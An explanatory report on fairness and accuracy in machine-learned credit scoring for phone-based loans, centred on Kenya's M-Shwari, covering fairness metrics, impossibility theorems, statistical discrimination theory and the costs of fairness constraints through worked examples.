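# Fairness and Accuracy in Machine-Learned Credit Decisions in Emerging Markets

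## How a phone-based loan is decided and how its fairness can be measured

Credit scoring estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, usually using data from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of past borrowing. Many people in Africa, Latin America and Asia have a thin file, a credit record too short or too empty for a bureau to produce an ordinary score. Lenders who want to serve them use alternative data (data other than credit history, such as phone use, mobile-money transactions or app purchases) and machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns associated with repayment in past loans and applies them to new applicants.

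Much of this lending is digital credit. People apply for these small loans, get a decision, receive the money and repay it by phone, without a loan officer. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022) describes such loans in Kenya, Tanzania, Malawi, Nigeria and Mexico. Most are due within a month, and some are as small as a dollar.

The model behind a phone-based loan may approve women, members of an ethnic group, or people in one region at lower rates, either because they repay less often or because the phone data describe them badly. A lender or regulator can constrain the model to treat groups more equally, but this may make it worse at telling repayers from defaulters. Whether it does, and by how much, depends partly on which of the several exact definitions of "fair" and "accurate" is used.

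### One loan, step by step

The best-known example of phone-based lending is M-Shwari, a savings and loan account in Kenya. The phone company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa (now NCBA) introduced it in November 2012. It is built on M-PESA, the mobile-money service Safaricom launched in 2007, which lets people hold and send money from a basic phone. *How M-Shwari Works* (Cook and McKay, 2015) and *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019), both produced with the bank's cooperation, explain how the loans work. The terms they give date from 2014 to 2016, but Robinson and colleagues listed the same fee and loan period in 2022.

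An applicant opens the account from a phone menu in under a minute. The bank takes the identity details from the applicant's SIM card registration and, for anyone who wants to borrow, checks them against the government's population register. The applicant also accepts nine pages of terms, which the bank publishes only on a website and few people read. Accepting them lets Safaricom share the applicant's phone records with the bank.

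The bank then looks at the customer's past six months. The records that Bharadwaj and colleagues obtained include how much airtime (prepaid calling credit) the customer bought, how many airtime advances they took, how much money came into their M-PESA wallet, its average balance, and how many different people they sent money to. The records also include the number of days on which the customer had less than two shillings of airtime left, which averaged 103 among customers near the line between approval and refusal.

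Some lenders without access to Safaricom's records rebuild a borrower's M-PESA statement from the text alerts that follow each transaction. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), a nine-month study of credit scoring firms in Nairobi, describes apps that do this by reading the text messages on the borrower's phone, with permission. Identity checks also give lenders a borrower's date of birth and gender, whether or not the model uses them.

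From these data the model calculates a predicted risk of default. One data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that banks normally use logistic regression, which has the form

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

Here the $x$'s are facts about the applicant, such as average balance, and the $b$'s are weights that the computer fits to past loans. $R$ always falls between 0 and 1, so a lender can read it as a probability. Firms may begin with hundreds of candidate variables but usually keep fewer than 20. They also tend to run an application model for new customers and a behavioural model for existing customers, which can also use their repayment records.

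The lender then sets a cut-off, the predicted default risk above which it refuses a loan. M-Shwari's bank applies an equivalent rule, refusing anyone below a fixed credit score, because its high scores mark safe customers. The bank calculates the score when the customer opens the account and never discloses it. Customers see only a loan limit, which is zero for those below the cut-off. Customers just above and just below the cut-off are much alike. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared those within about ten points of it and found no jump at the cut-off in age, gender, phone use or the rate of default on a first loan.

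A lender has to decide how much default risk to accept. M-Shwari charges a 7.5% fee, so a KSh 1,000 loan (about US$10 at the time) earns the bank KSh 75 if the customer repays and costs it KSh 1,000 if the customer repays nothing. On a single loan, the bank loses money on average when the default risk is above about 7%, even before its running costs. Lenders still accept much higher risk from new customers because those who repay borrow again. A bank product lead told Mwesigwa and colleagues that 20 to 30% of first-time borrowers in Kenya's mass market default and that the repeat customers cover the loss.

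A separate formula sets the first loan limit, which ranges from KSh 100 to KSh 10,000 at M-Shwari. The limit grows when the borrower repays on time. Customers with a zero limit can raise it by saving in the account. In a sample who joined between January and March 2016, those just below the cutoff for a positive limit began to receive one in April. Nearly everyone close to the cutoff borrowed the full amount allowed, so the limit effectively set the size of the loan. Limits therefore matter for fairness, since a lender could approve women and men equally often and still lend women less. One Nairobi start-up, which Mwesigwa and colleagues call Moonshot, moved away from yes-or-no decisions and starts riskier applicants on smaller sums.

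The money arrives in the customer's M-PESA wallet, and KSh 1,075 falls due on day 30. If the customer has not paid by day 31, the bank renews the loan for another month and adds 7.5% of the outstanding balance, which brings the debt to about KSh 1,156. By day 60 the customer loses access to Safaricom's airtime advances, and around day 62 the bank takes whatever is in the M-Shwari savings account. After a last warning on day 90, the bank reports the customer to a credit bureau on day 120 and writes off the loan. According to Cook and McKay, the bureau keeps the late payment on record for five years, even if the customer settles later. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that by 2020 Kenyan bureaus held negative records on more than 2.6 million people, about 15% of whom owed less than US$2.

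The lender also has to decide how late a loan must be to count as a default, and this determines the label, the outcome the model learns to predict. M-Shwari's published rate of non-performing loans, 2.2% at the end of 2014, counted loans still unpaid 90 days after the payout, which is 60 days after the due date. Counting every loan unpaid on day 31 would give a higher rate, and training on that label would produce a different model. Robinson and colleagues note that Kutchova, a phone loan in Malawi, made a profit despite a 15% default rate because so many borrowers paid late and incurred large late fees. A customer who always pays three weeks late is a bad risk under a strict label but a good customer under a loose one. If such customers are more common in one group than another, the strict label will make that group look riskier.

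A scorecard also needs repayment labels to train on. M-Shwari had no loans of its own at first, so the bank trained its first scorecard on the repayment of airtime advances. Within a few months 6.1% of the loans were non-performing at the 90-day mark, and the bank built a second scorecard from M-Shwari's own borrowers. The training data still left out everyone the bank had refused, because it had not seen whether they would repay (the problem of selective labels). The bank therefore tested a new scorecard on people the existing one rejected. As a group they were twice as risky, but Cook and McKay report that extra indicators identified a subset to whom the bank could lend, which allowed for about a million more customers.

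### How much lending this is

According to the World Bank's 2025 Global Findex survey, which Mwesigwa and colleagues cite, 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers, and 25% borrow only from them. The government also lends by phone through its Hustler Fund, which began in November 2022 and had reached 28 million borrowers by July 2026, according to Capital FM's *Hustler Fund disbursements hit Sh90bn as repeat borrowing, savings rise* (2026).

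Private non-bank lenders need a licence from the Central Bank of Kenya. Its *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) reports 252 licensed lenders in July 2026 and 8.37 million loans worth KSh 150.56 billion as of May. Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026) reports 281 lenders by the end of September and 9.6 million loans worth KSh 165.1 billion as of August. Ngugi (2026) calculates an average loan of about KSh 17,200 (roughly US$130) in *CBK Licenses 29 New Digital Lenders, Bringing Total to 281*.

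It is unclear what these totals count. The central bank refers to loans that lenders "had granted", which suggests every loan since licensing began. But M-Shwari alone made about 17 million loans in 2020, so the total either leaves out bank-run products like M-Shwari or counts only loans still open. The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) reports another central bank figure that fits the second reading. Digital loans outstanding were KSh 153.8 billion in June 2026, which is between the May and August totals and double the level of a year earlier. If the totals count only open loans, models decide well over 9.6 million loans a year.

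Hardly any of these decisions involve a person. In allAfrica's *AI Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026), Kevin Mutiso, chair of the Digital Financial Services Association of Kenya, the lenders' trade body, points out that no credit officer read millions of applications. He sensibly wants lenders to demand error rates for each customer segment from anyone who sells them a scoring model, but a model has more than one kind of error rate.

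### Measuring accuracy

Let $Y = 1$ for an applicant who would default and $Y = 0$ for one who would repay. Let $R$ be the predicted risk, $c$ the cut-off, and $G$ the applicant's group, for instance women or men. The lender approves the loan when $R \le c$.

The usual measure of how well a model ranks people is the AUC (short for "area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter $i$ a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer $j$, with ties counting half:

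$$\text{AUC} = P(R_i > R_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(R_i = R_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0)$$

With an AUC of 0.8, the model ranks the defaulter as riskier in 80 of every 100 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, if there are no ties. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Lenders often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which equals $2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$. The bank data scientist in Nairobi considered a Gini of 0.6 (an AUC of 0.8) good for a behavioural model and 0.3 (an AUC of 0.65) decent for an application model, where data are scarce.

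AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks people. Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged, but a lender who believed the halved numbers would expect half the defaults that actually occur. A good AUC therefore does not guarantee a low default rate, which also depends on who applies and where the lender sets the cut-off. The product lead quoted earlier was puzzled to see scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 followed by defaults of 15 to 30%, but a high Gini and a high default rate can occur together.

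Calibration is the property that the halved model lacks. A model is calibrated if, at every level of predicted risk, that share of people really does default:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid R = r) = r \quad \text{for every } r$$

Of 1,000 applicants with a predicted risk of 10%, about 100 should default. A lender needs predictions to match outcomes in this way to set a sensible cut-off or price.

### Measuring fairness

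Calibration can hold for everyone together and fail for each group. Suppose the 1,000 applicants at 10% are 500 women, of whom 30 default, and 500 men, of whom 70 do. The overall figure is right, but the model overstates the women's risk (really 6%) and understates the men's (14%). Calibration within groups rules this out:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid R = r, G = g) = r \quad \text{for every } r \text{ and every group } g$$

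Under this standard, a predicted risk of 10% means that 10 in 100 women default and also that 10 in 100 men do.

Demographic parity concerns approvals and ignores repayment altogether. For two groups $a$ and $b$ it is the condition

$$P(R \le c \mid G = a) = P(R \le c \mid G = b)$$

A lender meets demographic parity by approving the same share of each group, for example 60% of women and 60% of men. This measure is attractive because anyone with the approval records can check it. The usual objection is that a lender could meet it by approving reliable men and a random selection of women, which would leave some women with loans they could not repay.

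Equal opportunity, a term that Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), compares only the people who would repay:

$$P(R \le c \mid Y = 0, G = a) = P(R \le c \mid Y = 0, G = b)$$

Under equal opportunity, if 80 of every 100 creditworthy women get a loan, so do 80 of every 100 creditworthy men. Many people find this the most natural standard for credit. It is harder to check than demographic parity because a lender has no record of whether refused applicants would have repaid.

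Equal opportunity deals with one kind of mistake, refusing a person who would have repaid. The lender's other mistake is approving a person who then defaults. "Equal error rates" means that each mistake is equally common in every group.

### Why they cannot all hold

In 2016 two papers proved, in slightly different forms, that a model cannot have both calibration within groups and equal error rates when the groups default at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. The papers were *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, which dealt with scores that predict reoffending. In an invented example, a model sorts applicants into two levels, 10% risk and 40% risk, and is calibrated within both groups. The lender's cut-off is 25%.

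| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At 10% risk (approved) | 800, of whom 80 default | 400, of whom 40 default |
| At 40% risk (refused) | 200, of whom 80 would default | 600, of whom 240 would default |
| Default rate of the whole group | 16% | 28% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Share of repayers approved | 720 of 840 (86%) | 360 of 720 (50%) |
| Share of defaulters approved | 80 of 160 (50%) | 40 of 280 (14%) |
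| AUC | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The predictions are equally well calibrated in the two groups and rank people equally well in both, and everyone faces the same cut-off. Even so, a person who would repay has a 50% chance of getting a loan in group B, against 86% in group A. This is because group B has more people with a predicted default risk of 40%, who are refused even though most of them would repay.

The lender could give repayers in both groups the same chance of a loan by approving about 429 of the 600 group B applicants at the 40% level. Then 86% of repayers in each group would get a loan, but so would three quarters of group B's defaulters, compared with half of group A's. The lender would also be treating people with the same predicted risk differently depending on their group. Equal opportunity is therefore compatible with calibrated predictions if each group has its own approval rule, but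 the lender cannot equalise both kinds of mistake.

Chouldechova's algebra shows that this is no accident of the numbers. Let $p$ be a group's default rate and $v$ the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Write $t$ for the share of the group's defaulters whom the lender refuses and $f$ for the share of its repayers whom the lender refuses. Out of $N$ applicants the lender refuses $Npt$ defaulters and $N(1-p)f$ repayers, so $v = pt / (pt + (1-p)f)$. Rearranged, this gives

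$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t$$

In the table, $v$ is 40% for both groups. If two groups have the same $v$ and $t$ but different $p$, their $f$ must also differ, unless $v = 1$, meaning every refused applicant would have defaulted.

Kleinberg and colleagues used no cut-off. They compared groups by the average predicted risk of their defaulters, $x$, and of their repayers, $y$. If the model is calibrated, a group's average predicted risk equals its default rate $p$, so $px + (1-p)y = p$, which gives $p = y/(1 - x + y)$. Two groups with the same $x$ and $y$ must then have the same default rate, unless $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which means the model is never wrong. In the example, the average predicted risk of repayers is 14% in group A and 25% in group B.

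The measures conflict more when the groups' default rates are further apart. By Chouldechova's formula, if $v$ and $t$ are the same for both groups, the share of repayers refused in each group is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. At default rates of 16% and 28%, the lender refuses group B's repayers about twice as often as group A's. At 20% and 22%, it would refuse them about 13% more often.

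## Statistical discrimination: judging people by group averages when records are thin

A lender that knows less about the people in one group may refuse that group's good applicants more often, even if the group repays as well as others and the lender bears it no ill will. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual partly by the average of a group because information on the individual is incomplete. They developed the theory in the 1970s for employers who judge workers by test scores, and it applies to lenders almost unchanged.

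### The best guess about one applicant

Edmund Phelps set out an early model of statistical discrimination in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). In his model, an employer cannot see how productive a job applicant will be, so it combines the applicant's test score with the average productivity of the applicant's group. Aigner and Cain restated and criticised the model in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977).

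In a lending version, each applicant has a quality $q$, a number that is higher for people more likely to repay. The lender cannot see $q$. It sees a signal $s = q + u$, such as a score calculated from phone records, where $u$ is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to quality. If the average quality in the applicant's group is $\mu$, the lender can start from $\mu$ and move a fraction $w$ of the way towards the signal:

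$$\hat{q} = \mu + w(s - \mu) = (1-w)\mu + ws$$

The error in this estimate is $q - \hat{q} = (1-w)(q-\mu) - wu$, so the average squared error is

$$(1-w)^2\,\text{var}(q) + w^2\,\text{var}(u)$$

A larger $w$ shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where $(1-w)\,\text{var}(q) = w\,\text{var}(u)$, which gives

$$w = \frac{\text{var}(q)}{\text{var}(q) + \text{var}(u)}$$

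The value of $w$ ranges from 0, when the signal is useless and everyone in the group gets the same estimate, to 1, when the signal has no noise and the group average doesn't affect the estimate. If quality and noise both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, $\hat{q}$ is the true average quality of everyone in the group with that signal, so the lender is right on average about each group, much as calibration within groups requires.

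Group membership can change the estimate through $\mu$ or through $w$. Phelps assumed that social disadvantage made black workers less productive on average, so an employer would expect less of a black worker than of a white worker with the same score. Aigner and Cain thought it more realistic to assume that the test was less reliable for black workers, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for black students. A thin credit file similarly makes a borrower's score less reliable.

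### Thick files and thin files

Take two groups with the same average quality, 600, and the same standard deviation, 50. One group has thick files, and the noise in its signals has a standard deviation of 25. The other has thin files and a noise of 75. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the weights are

$$w_{\text{thick}} = \frac{2500}{2500 + 625} = 0.8 \qquad w_{\text{thin}} = \frac{2500}{2500 + 5625} = 0.31$$

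An applicant with a signal of 700 gets an estimate of 680 with a thick file and 631 with a thin one. As at M-Shwari, a higher number means a safer customer, so the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is below the cut-off.

| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict cut-off (650)** | | |
| Signal an applicant needs | 662.5 | 762.5 |
| Share of the group approved | 13% | 4% |
| Chance of approval for a person of quality 700 | 93% | 20% |
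| **Loose cut-off (560)** | | |
| Signal an applicant needs | 550 | 470 |
| Share of the group approved | 81% | 93% |
| Chance of approval for a person of quality 520 | 12% | 75% |

Noise pulls the estimates for thin-file applicants towards 600, whether their true quality is higher or lower. In both groups about 16% of people have a true quality above 650, but the lender can identify few of them among the thin files. When the cut-off is 560, the same pull helps thin-file applicants. About 79% of them have a true quality above 560, but the lender approves 93%, including many who are likely to default.

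Equal opportunity fails here even though the groups are equally creditworthy and everyone faces the same cut-off. Unequal information is therefore enough to make the fairness measures conflict, even when default rates are equal.

The harm to a group with thin records depends on the lender turning some applicants away. Aigner and Cain showed that if an employer hires everyone and pays each worker their estimated ability, two groups with the same average ability earn the same average wage, even if the test is noisier for one of them. Good workers in the noisier group lose and poor ones gain by the same amount. A gap in the averages appears when the employer hires only workers whose estimates are above a cutoff. In their extreme case, the test is perfect for white workers and useless for black workers, and the employer hires half of the white workers and none of the black ones. They thought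 the cutoff model suited college admissions better than jobs, but it also suits lending, because a refused applicant gets nothing.

Aigner and Cain found that noise can also lead to unequal treatment when employers dislike risk. Such employers will mark down a group whose members are harder to predict, even when the estimates are the same. Aigner and Cain doubted that this discount could be large, because big firms can absorb the risk, less cautious firms can outbid the others, and a large discount would reward anyone who invented a better test for that group. Lenders' interest in alternative data fits this last point, since a phone record is in effect a new test for people whom the old test measured badly.

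### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps took the differences between groups as given. Kenneth Arrow showed in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973) that employers' beliefs can create them. Coate and Loury (1993) developed this idea in a model of promotion in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* Workers decide whether to acquire a skill, and employers see only a noisy sign of who has it. An employer who expects few skilled workers in a group demands a stronger sign from its members. This can reduce their reward for acquiring the skill, so fewer of them acquire it.

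A credit version with invented numbers shows how this works. People can become reliable borrowers at some cost, for instance by building up savings first. In both groups, A and B, this cost is spread evenly from nothing to the full value of a loan. Records clearly identify a quarter of reliable people as reliable and three quarters of unreliable people as unreliable. All other records are unclear, and the lender approves a group's applicants with unclear records only if at least 80% of them are reliable.

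Suppose the lender believes that 300 of the 400 people in group A are reliable, but only 100 of the 400 in group B.

- In group A, 225 reliable and 25 unreliable people have unclear records. That is 90% reliable, so the lender approves them.
- In group B, 75 reliable and 75 unreliable people have unclear records. That is 50% reliable, so the lender refuses them.

In group A, a reliable person always gets a loan and an unreliable one gets it a quarter of the time. Becoming reliable raises the chance of a loan by 75 percentage points, which makes it worthwhile for 75% of people. In group B, a reliable person gets a loan a quarter of the time and an unreliable one never does, so becoming reliable is worthwhile for only 25%. The lender's beliefs turn out to be correct. It approves 325 people in group A and 25 in group B, though the groups started out identical.

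In Coate and Loury's notation, $\pi$ is the share of a group that employers believe to have the skill, $s^*(\pi)$ is the standard they then set, $\beta(s)$ is a worker's expected gain from acquiring the skill under standard $s$, and $G(c)$ is the share of workers whose cost is at most $c$. A belief confirms itself when

$$\pi = G(\beta(s^*(\pi)))$$

Discrimination between identical groups is possible when this equation has more than one solution, as in the credit example, where 75% and 25% both solve it. One lender alone cannot move group B to the better solution. Applicants do not know which lender they will face, so one generous lender would hardly change their decisions, and half of the extra people it approved would be unreliable.

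In Coate and Loury's model, the government could sometimes break the pattern by requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate, the equivalent of demographic parity. But employers who still expected little of a group might meet the requirement by lowering the standard so far that its members no longer needed the skill, which would confirm the employers' low expectations. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) tested both possibilities in experiments, reported in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*. They easily reproduced the good outcome but not the bad one, because participants invested more than the theory predicted.

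The theory depends on people knowing roughly what standard they face. That is doubtful for phone loans, since M-Shwari's customers never learn their score. A simpler feedback loop may matter more in credit. People whom lenders refuse build no repayment record, so they remain hard to judge.

### Dislike, accurate averages and mistaken ones

Taste-based discrimination means treating a group worse out of dislike, even at a cost. Gary Becker introduced the idea in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). A lender that discriminates this way sets a stricter cut-off for the group it dislikes and gives up profitable loans, which a less prejudiced competitor can make. Competition should therefore reduce this kind of discrimination over time, but it does not reduce accurate statistical discrimination, because that is profitable.

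Becker's theory also suggests a test. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, the people it barely approves from that group should default less often than the people it barely approves from other groups. Equal default rates among these borrowers suggest that the lender applies the same standard to everyone.

A lender may also be wrong about a group. Aigner and Cain thought that competition would remove employers who made such mistakes. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues are less confident in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019), because people often get too little feedback to correct a false belief. For example, a lender that wrongly thinks a group is risky refuses its members and never finds out that they would have repaid.

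Bohren and colleagues showed that researchers can easily mistake false beliefs for dislike. In their experiment, participants acting as employers read 20 profiles and offered each worker a wage for answering questions. They offered less to Americans than to Indians and less to women than to men. Americans and Indians did equally well, and women did worse than men by more than the wage gap. A researcher who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would conclude that they disliked Americans and men. But when Bohren and colleagues asked the employers what they expected, most of the apparent dislike turned out to come from false beliefs. The employers thought Americans would do much worse than Indians and women only slightly worse than men. When they learned the true averages, they changed their offers accordingly.

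Bohren and colleagues reviewed studies of discrimination published in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that only 6.7% accounted for inaccurate beliefs about groups. Audit studies of loan officers are also limited, because they can show that officers treat matched applicants differently but not why.

A scoring model's errors don't come from dislike of a group, but a model that is not calibrated within groups misestimates risk much as a loan officer with false beliefs about a group would. The lender can detect this error only among the people it approved, because it does not observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

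### The main test: American mortgages

The fullest attempt to measure the harm from noisy records comes from the United States. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million people to property records and marketing data. They inferred each person's ethnicity from their name and address, and used the credit bureau's estimate of their income. They followed mortgage applicants from 2009 to 2016 and tested how well a standard credit score predicted default over the next two years.

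Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson used the applicants' other debts, mainly credit cards and car loans, as a substitute. About 91% of refused applicants had at least one such debt. The substitute is imperfect because, among approved applicants, only 35% of those who defaulted on the mortgage had also fallen 90 days behind on another loan.

The score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for the poorest quarter. The researchers tried to close the gaps by training a separate model for each group and by giving the groups equal weight in a common model, but neither made much difference. With a machine-learning method, the AUCs were 0.887 and 0.840 for a common model and 0.887 and 0.839 for separate ones.

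Differences in the thickness of credit files, past defaults and types of account explained more of the gap, 46% for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones. The score had an AUC of about 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts.

Blattner and Nelson estimated how many refusals the noise caused by modelling a lender who uses the weighted average described above to combine the credit score with everything else the lender knows. For this they needed the default risk of applicants who were only just approved. American regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks lend more there just before an examination, so Blattner and Nelson used the default rate on those extra loans. It was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which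 gives little sign of taste-based discrimination. However, the margins of error are wide, and the test assumes that lenders' beliefs are accurate.

In the model, the estimated standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. Blattner and Nelson then calculated that if scores were equally precise for both groups and nothing else changed, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for non-minority applicants. The gap would fall from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points, so noisier scores account for nearly half of it.

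They summarise the result as a halving of the gap for disadvantaged groups, but the gap halves only for minorities. Equal precision would raise the approval rate of low-income applicants by 0.8 points, from 35.7% to 36.5%, and leave a gap of 17 points. In the model, their scores contain only about 1.2 times as much noise, and the estimates for this group are the least reliable.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute the conclusion that better algorithms cannot solve the problem. They trained a machine-learning model on a million American credit files and compared it with a conventional score. The average AUC rose from about 0.85 to 0.91, and accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, partly because the model predicted better from thin files. They did not know borrowers' ethnicity, so they used where people lived as a proxy.

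The two studies conflict less than it seems. Blattner and Nelson's own machine-learning model raised the AUC from 0.774 to 0.840 for minority applicants and from 0.829 to 0.887 for the rest. Minority applicants gained slightly more, but most of the gap between the groups remained. A better model helps, but it cannot recover information missing from the credit file.

### Countries where most files are thin

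The American figures do not transfer to Kenya or Mexico, though the mechanism should. In the United States, lenders know most applicants well, and only a minority have thin files. Where nearly everyone has a thin file, noise is high for all groups, so it may explain little of the gap between women and men and still keep credit from many good applicants of both sexes. Noise will widen the gap if one group's records are thinner than the other's, for example if women share phones more often than men.

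The effect may also run in the opposite direction in Kenya. American mortgage lenders approved about half of non-minority applicants and a smaller share of minority applicants, so their cut-off was strict. Digital lenders in Kenya accept far more defaults on first loans. If their cut-off is loose enough for the average applicant to pass, thin files raise approval rates, and better data would lead lenders to refuse more people from the group with the thinnest files. A regulator who looked only at approval rates could mistake those refusals for growing unfairness.

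Adding new data does not always narrow the gap in accuracy between groups. When Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files omit, the gap did not shrink. Their study would be hard to repeat elsewhere because it relied on credit bureau records of other loans held by refused applicants.

### Whether accurate discrimination is fair

Suppose two groups really differ in average quality, 600 against 580, and both have thin files with a noise of 75. Two applicants with identical records, one from each group, then get estimates about 14 points apart. With thick files the difference would be 4 points. The less a lender knows about people, the more it relies on group averages, and a reliable person from the lower group is penalized for other people's defaults. Aigner and Cain did not regard this as economic discrimination, but they still called the inequality "profoundly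 disturbing".

The averages may also reflect injustice. A group may repay less because its members had worse schooling or lower pay, or, as in Coate and Loury's model, because lenders expected little of them. According to Quartz, the economist William Spriggs considered the concept of statistical discrimination an example of racism in economics, because it presents bigoted beliefs as the result of observing real differences.

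The best argument for using group averages is that a lender with incomplete information has to use some kind of average. The economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging people by their group's average instead of their own characteristics. Aigner and Cain questioned whether a test score is a person's own characteristic, since it too only indicates how people with that score perform on average. A lender that ignores the two group averages must use a common one. If the groups are the same size, the common average is 590, and using it lowers the score of every thin-file applicant in the 600 group by about 7 points and raises the score of every one in the 580 group by the same amount. Some of the applicants whose scores rise will get loans they cannot repay.

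This reply shows that using averages is not wrong in itself, but not that lenders should use averages for sex or ethnicity. Applicants can improve their estimates by building up a balance or repaying on time, but they cannot change their ethnic group. The reply is also weaker when the lender could learn more at a modest cost. A lender can start thin-file applicants on small loans, as Moonshot does in Nairobi, and absorb the losses from those who default. If it refuses them instead, those who would have repaid go without the loan.

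## What a fairness constraint costs a lender

A lender that refuses women more often than men can close the gap by approving more women, refusing more men, or learning more about the women it now refuses. These options cost the lender different amounts and help different people.

### One thousand men and one thousand women

Take a lender that makes loans of 100. It earns 15 when a borrower repays and loses 85 when a borrower defaults, so its average profit on a loan with default risk $p$ is

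$$15(1-p) - 85p = 15 - 100p$$

The lender breaks even at a risk of 15%. Its predictions are calibrated for women and for men, and 1,000 of each apply.

| Default risk | Average profit per loan | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 400 | 200 |
| 10% | 5 | 300 | 300 |
| 20% | −5 | 200 | 300 |
| 30% | −15 | 100 | 200 |

With no constraint, the lender approves everyone at 5% or 10%, which is 70% of the men and 50% of the women. It makes 5,500 on the men and 3,500 on the women, or 9,000 in all.

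Suppose a regulator now requires demographic parity. The lender can approve 200 of the women at 20% risk, which brings both groups' approval rates to 70% and costs 200 × 5 = 1,000. It can instead refuse 200 of the men at 10% risk, which brings both rates to 50% and also costs 1,000. Any common approval rate between these two costs the same, about 11% of profit.

The lender is indifferent between the two options, but they affect applicants differently. In the first case, 200 more women get loans, of whom 160 repay and 40 default. In the second case, no woman gains anything, and 180 men who would have repaid don't get loans. The second case is an example of levelling down, which means meeting an equality constraint by treating the better-off group worse.

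Small changes in these figures make one option cheaper than the other. If the lender earned 16 on a good loan and lost 84 on a bad one, raising the women's approval rate to 70% would cost 800 and cutting the men's to 50% would cost 1,200. At 14 and 86, the costs would be reversed. Group size matters too. In the tied case, if only 500 women applied, with the same mix of risks, raising their rate would cost 500, while cutting the men's would still cost 1,000.

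Under equal opportunity, levelling down becomes cheaper than levelling up in this example. The lender approves 650 of the 880 men who would repay (74%) and 460 of the 840 women who would repay (55%). Raising the women's rate to 74% means approving about 201 more women at 20% risk, which costs about 1,003. Lowering the men's rate to 55% means refusing about 187 men at 10% risk, which costs about 934. A lender that cares only about profit will therefore refuse the men. A regulator could forbid this by also requiring that men's approval rate not fall, which would cost the lender only 69 more.

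The example exaggerates the cost of small corrections because its risks come in steps. In a real portfolio, the first extra woman approved has a risk just above 15% and costs the lender almost nothing. Each further approval costs slightly more, so the total cost grows roughly with the square of the gap.

### Better data, and who has a reason to collect it

Now suppose the lender buys data that splits the 300 women at 20% risk into 150 at 10% and 150 at 30%, and it approves the lower-risk group. Women's approvals rise to 65%, profit rises to 9,750, and no man loses a loan. Demographic parity now costs 250, because the lender can achieve it by refusing 50 men. Levelling down is now much cheaper than approving 50 more women, which would mean lending at 30% risk and would cost 750.

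The constraint also makes the data worth more to the lender. They raise an unconstrained lender's profit by 750, but raise profit under demographic parity by 1,500, from 8,000 to 9,500. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equal opportunity, made this stronger incentive to improve predictions a main argument for it. When a model predicts badly for a small group, an unconstrained lender refuses most applicants from that group. Under the constraint, the lender bears the cost of the bad predictions and, unlike the applicants, can improve them.

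*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) reports that Fu and colleagues (2022) found that requiring equal impact can reduce a firm's incentive to invest in accuracy and leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

The worked example can also produce this result. Suppose the new data concern men and split the 200 men at 20% risk into halves at 10% and 30%. An unconstrained lender approves 100 more men and gains 500. Under demographic parity the lender gains nothing, because to approve the men at 10% risk it must also approve more women, at a loss that exactly cancels the gain. Equal opportunity also eliminates the gain. So a constraint can double the gain from better data about the group with fewer approvals and remove the gain from better data about the other group. If a new source of phone data would improve predictions for everyone, a constraint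 could either raise or lower the lender's total gain from using it.

### Separate cut-offs

Raising women's approvals to 70% requires a looser cut-off for women than for men. Hardt and colleagues showed that a lender can meet equal opportunity at the lowest cost by keeping its model unchanged and choosing one cut-off for each group. Equalising both kinds of mistake across groups usually also requires the lender to approve some applicants between two cut-offs at random.

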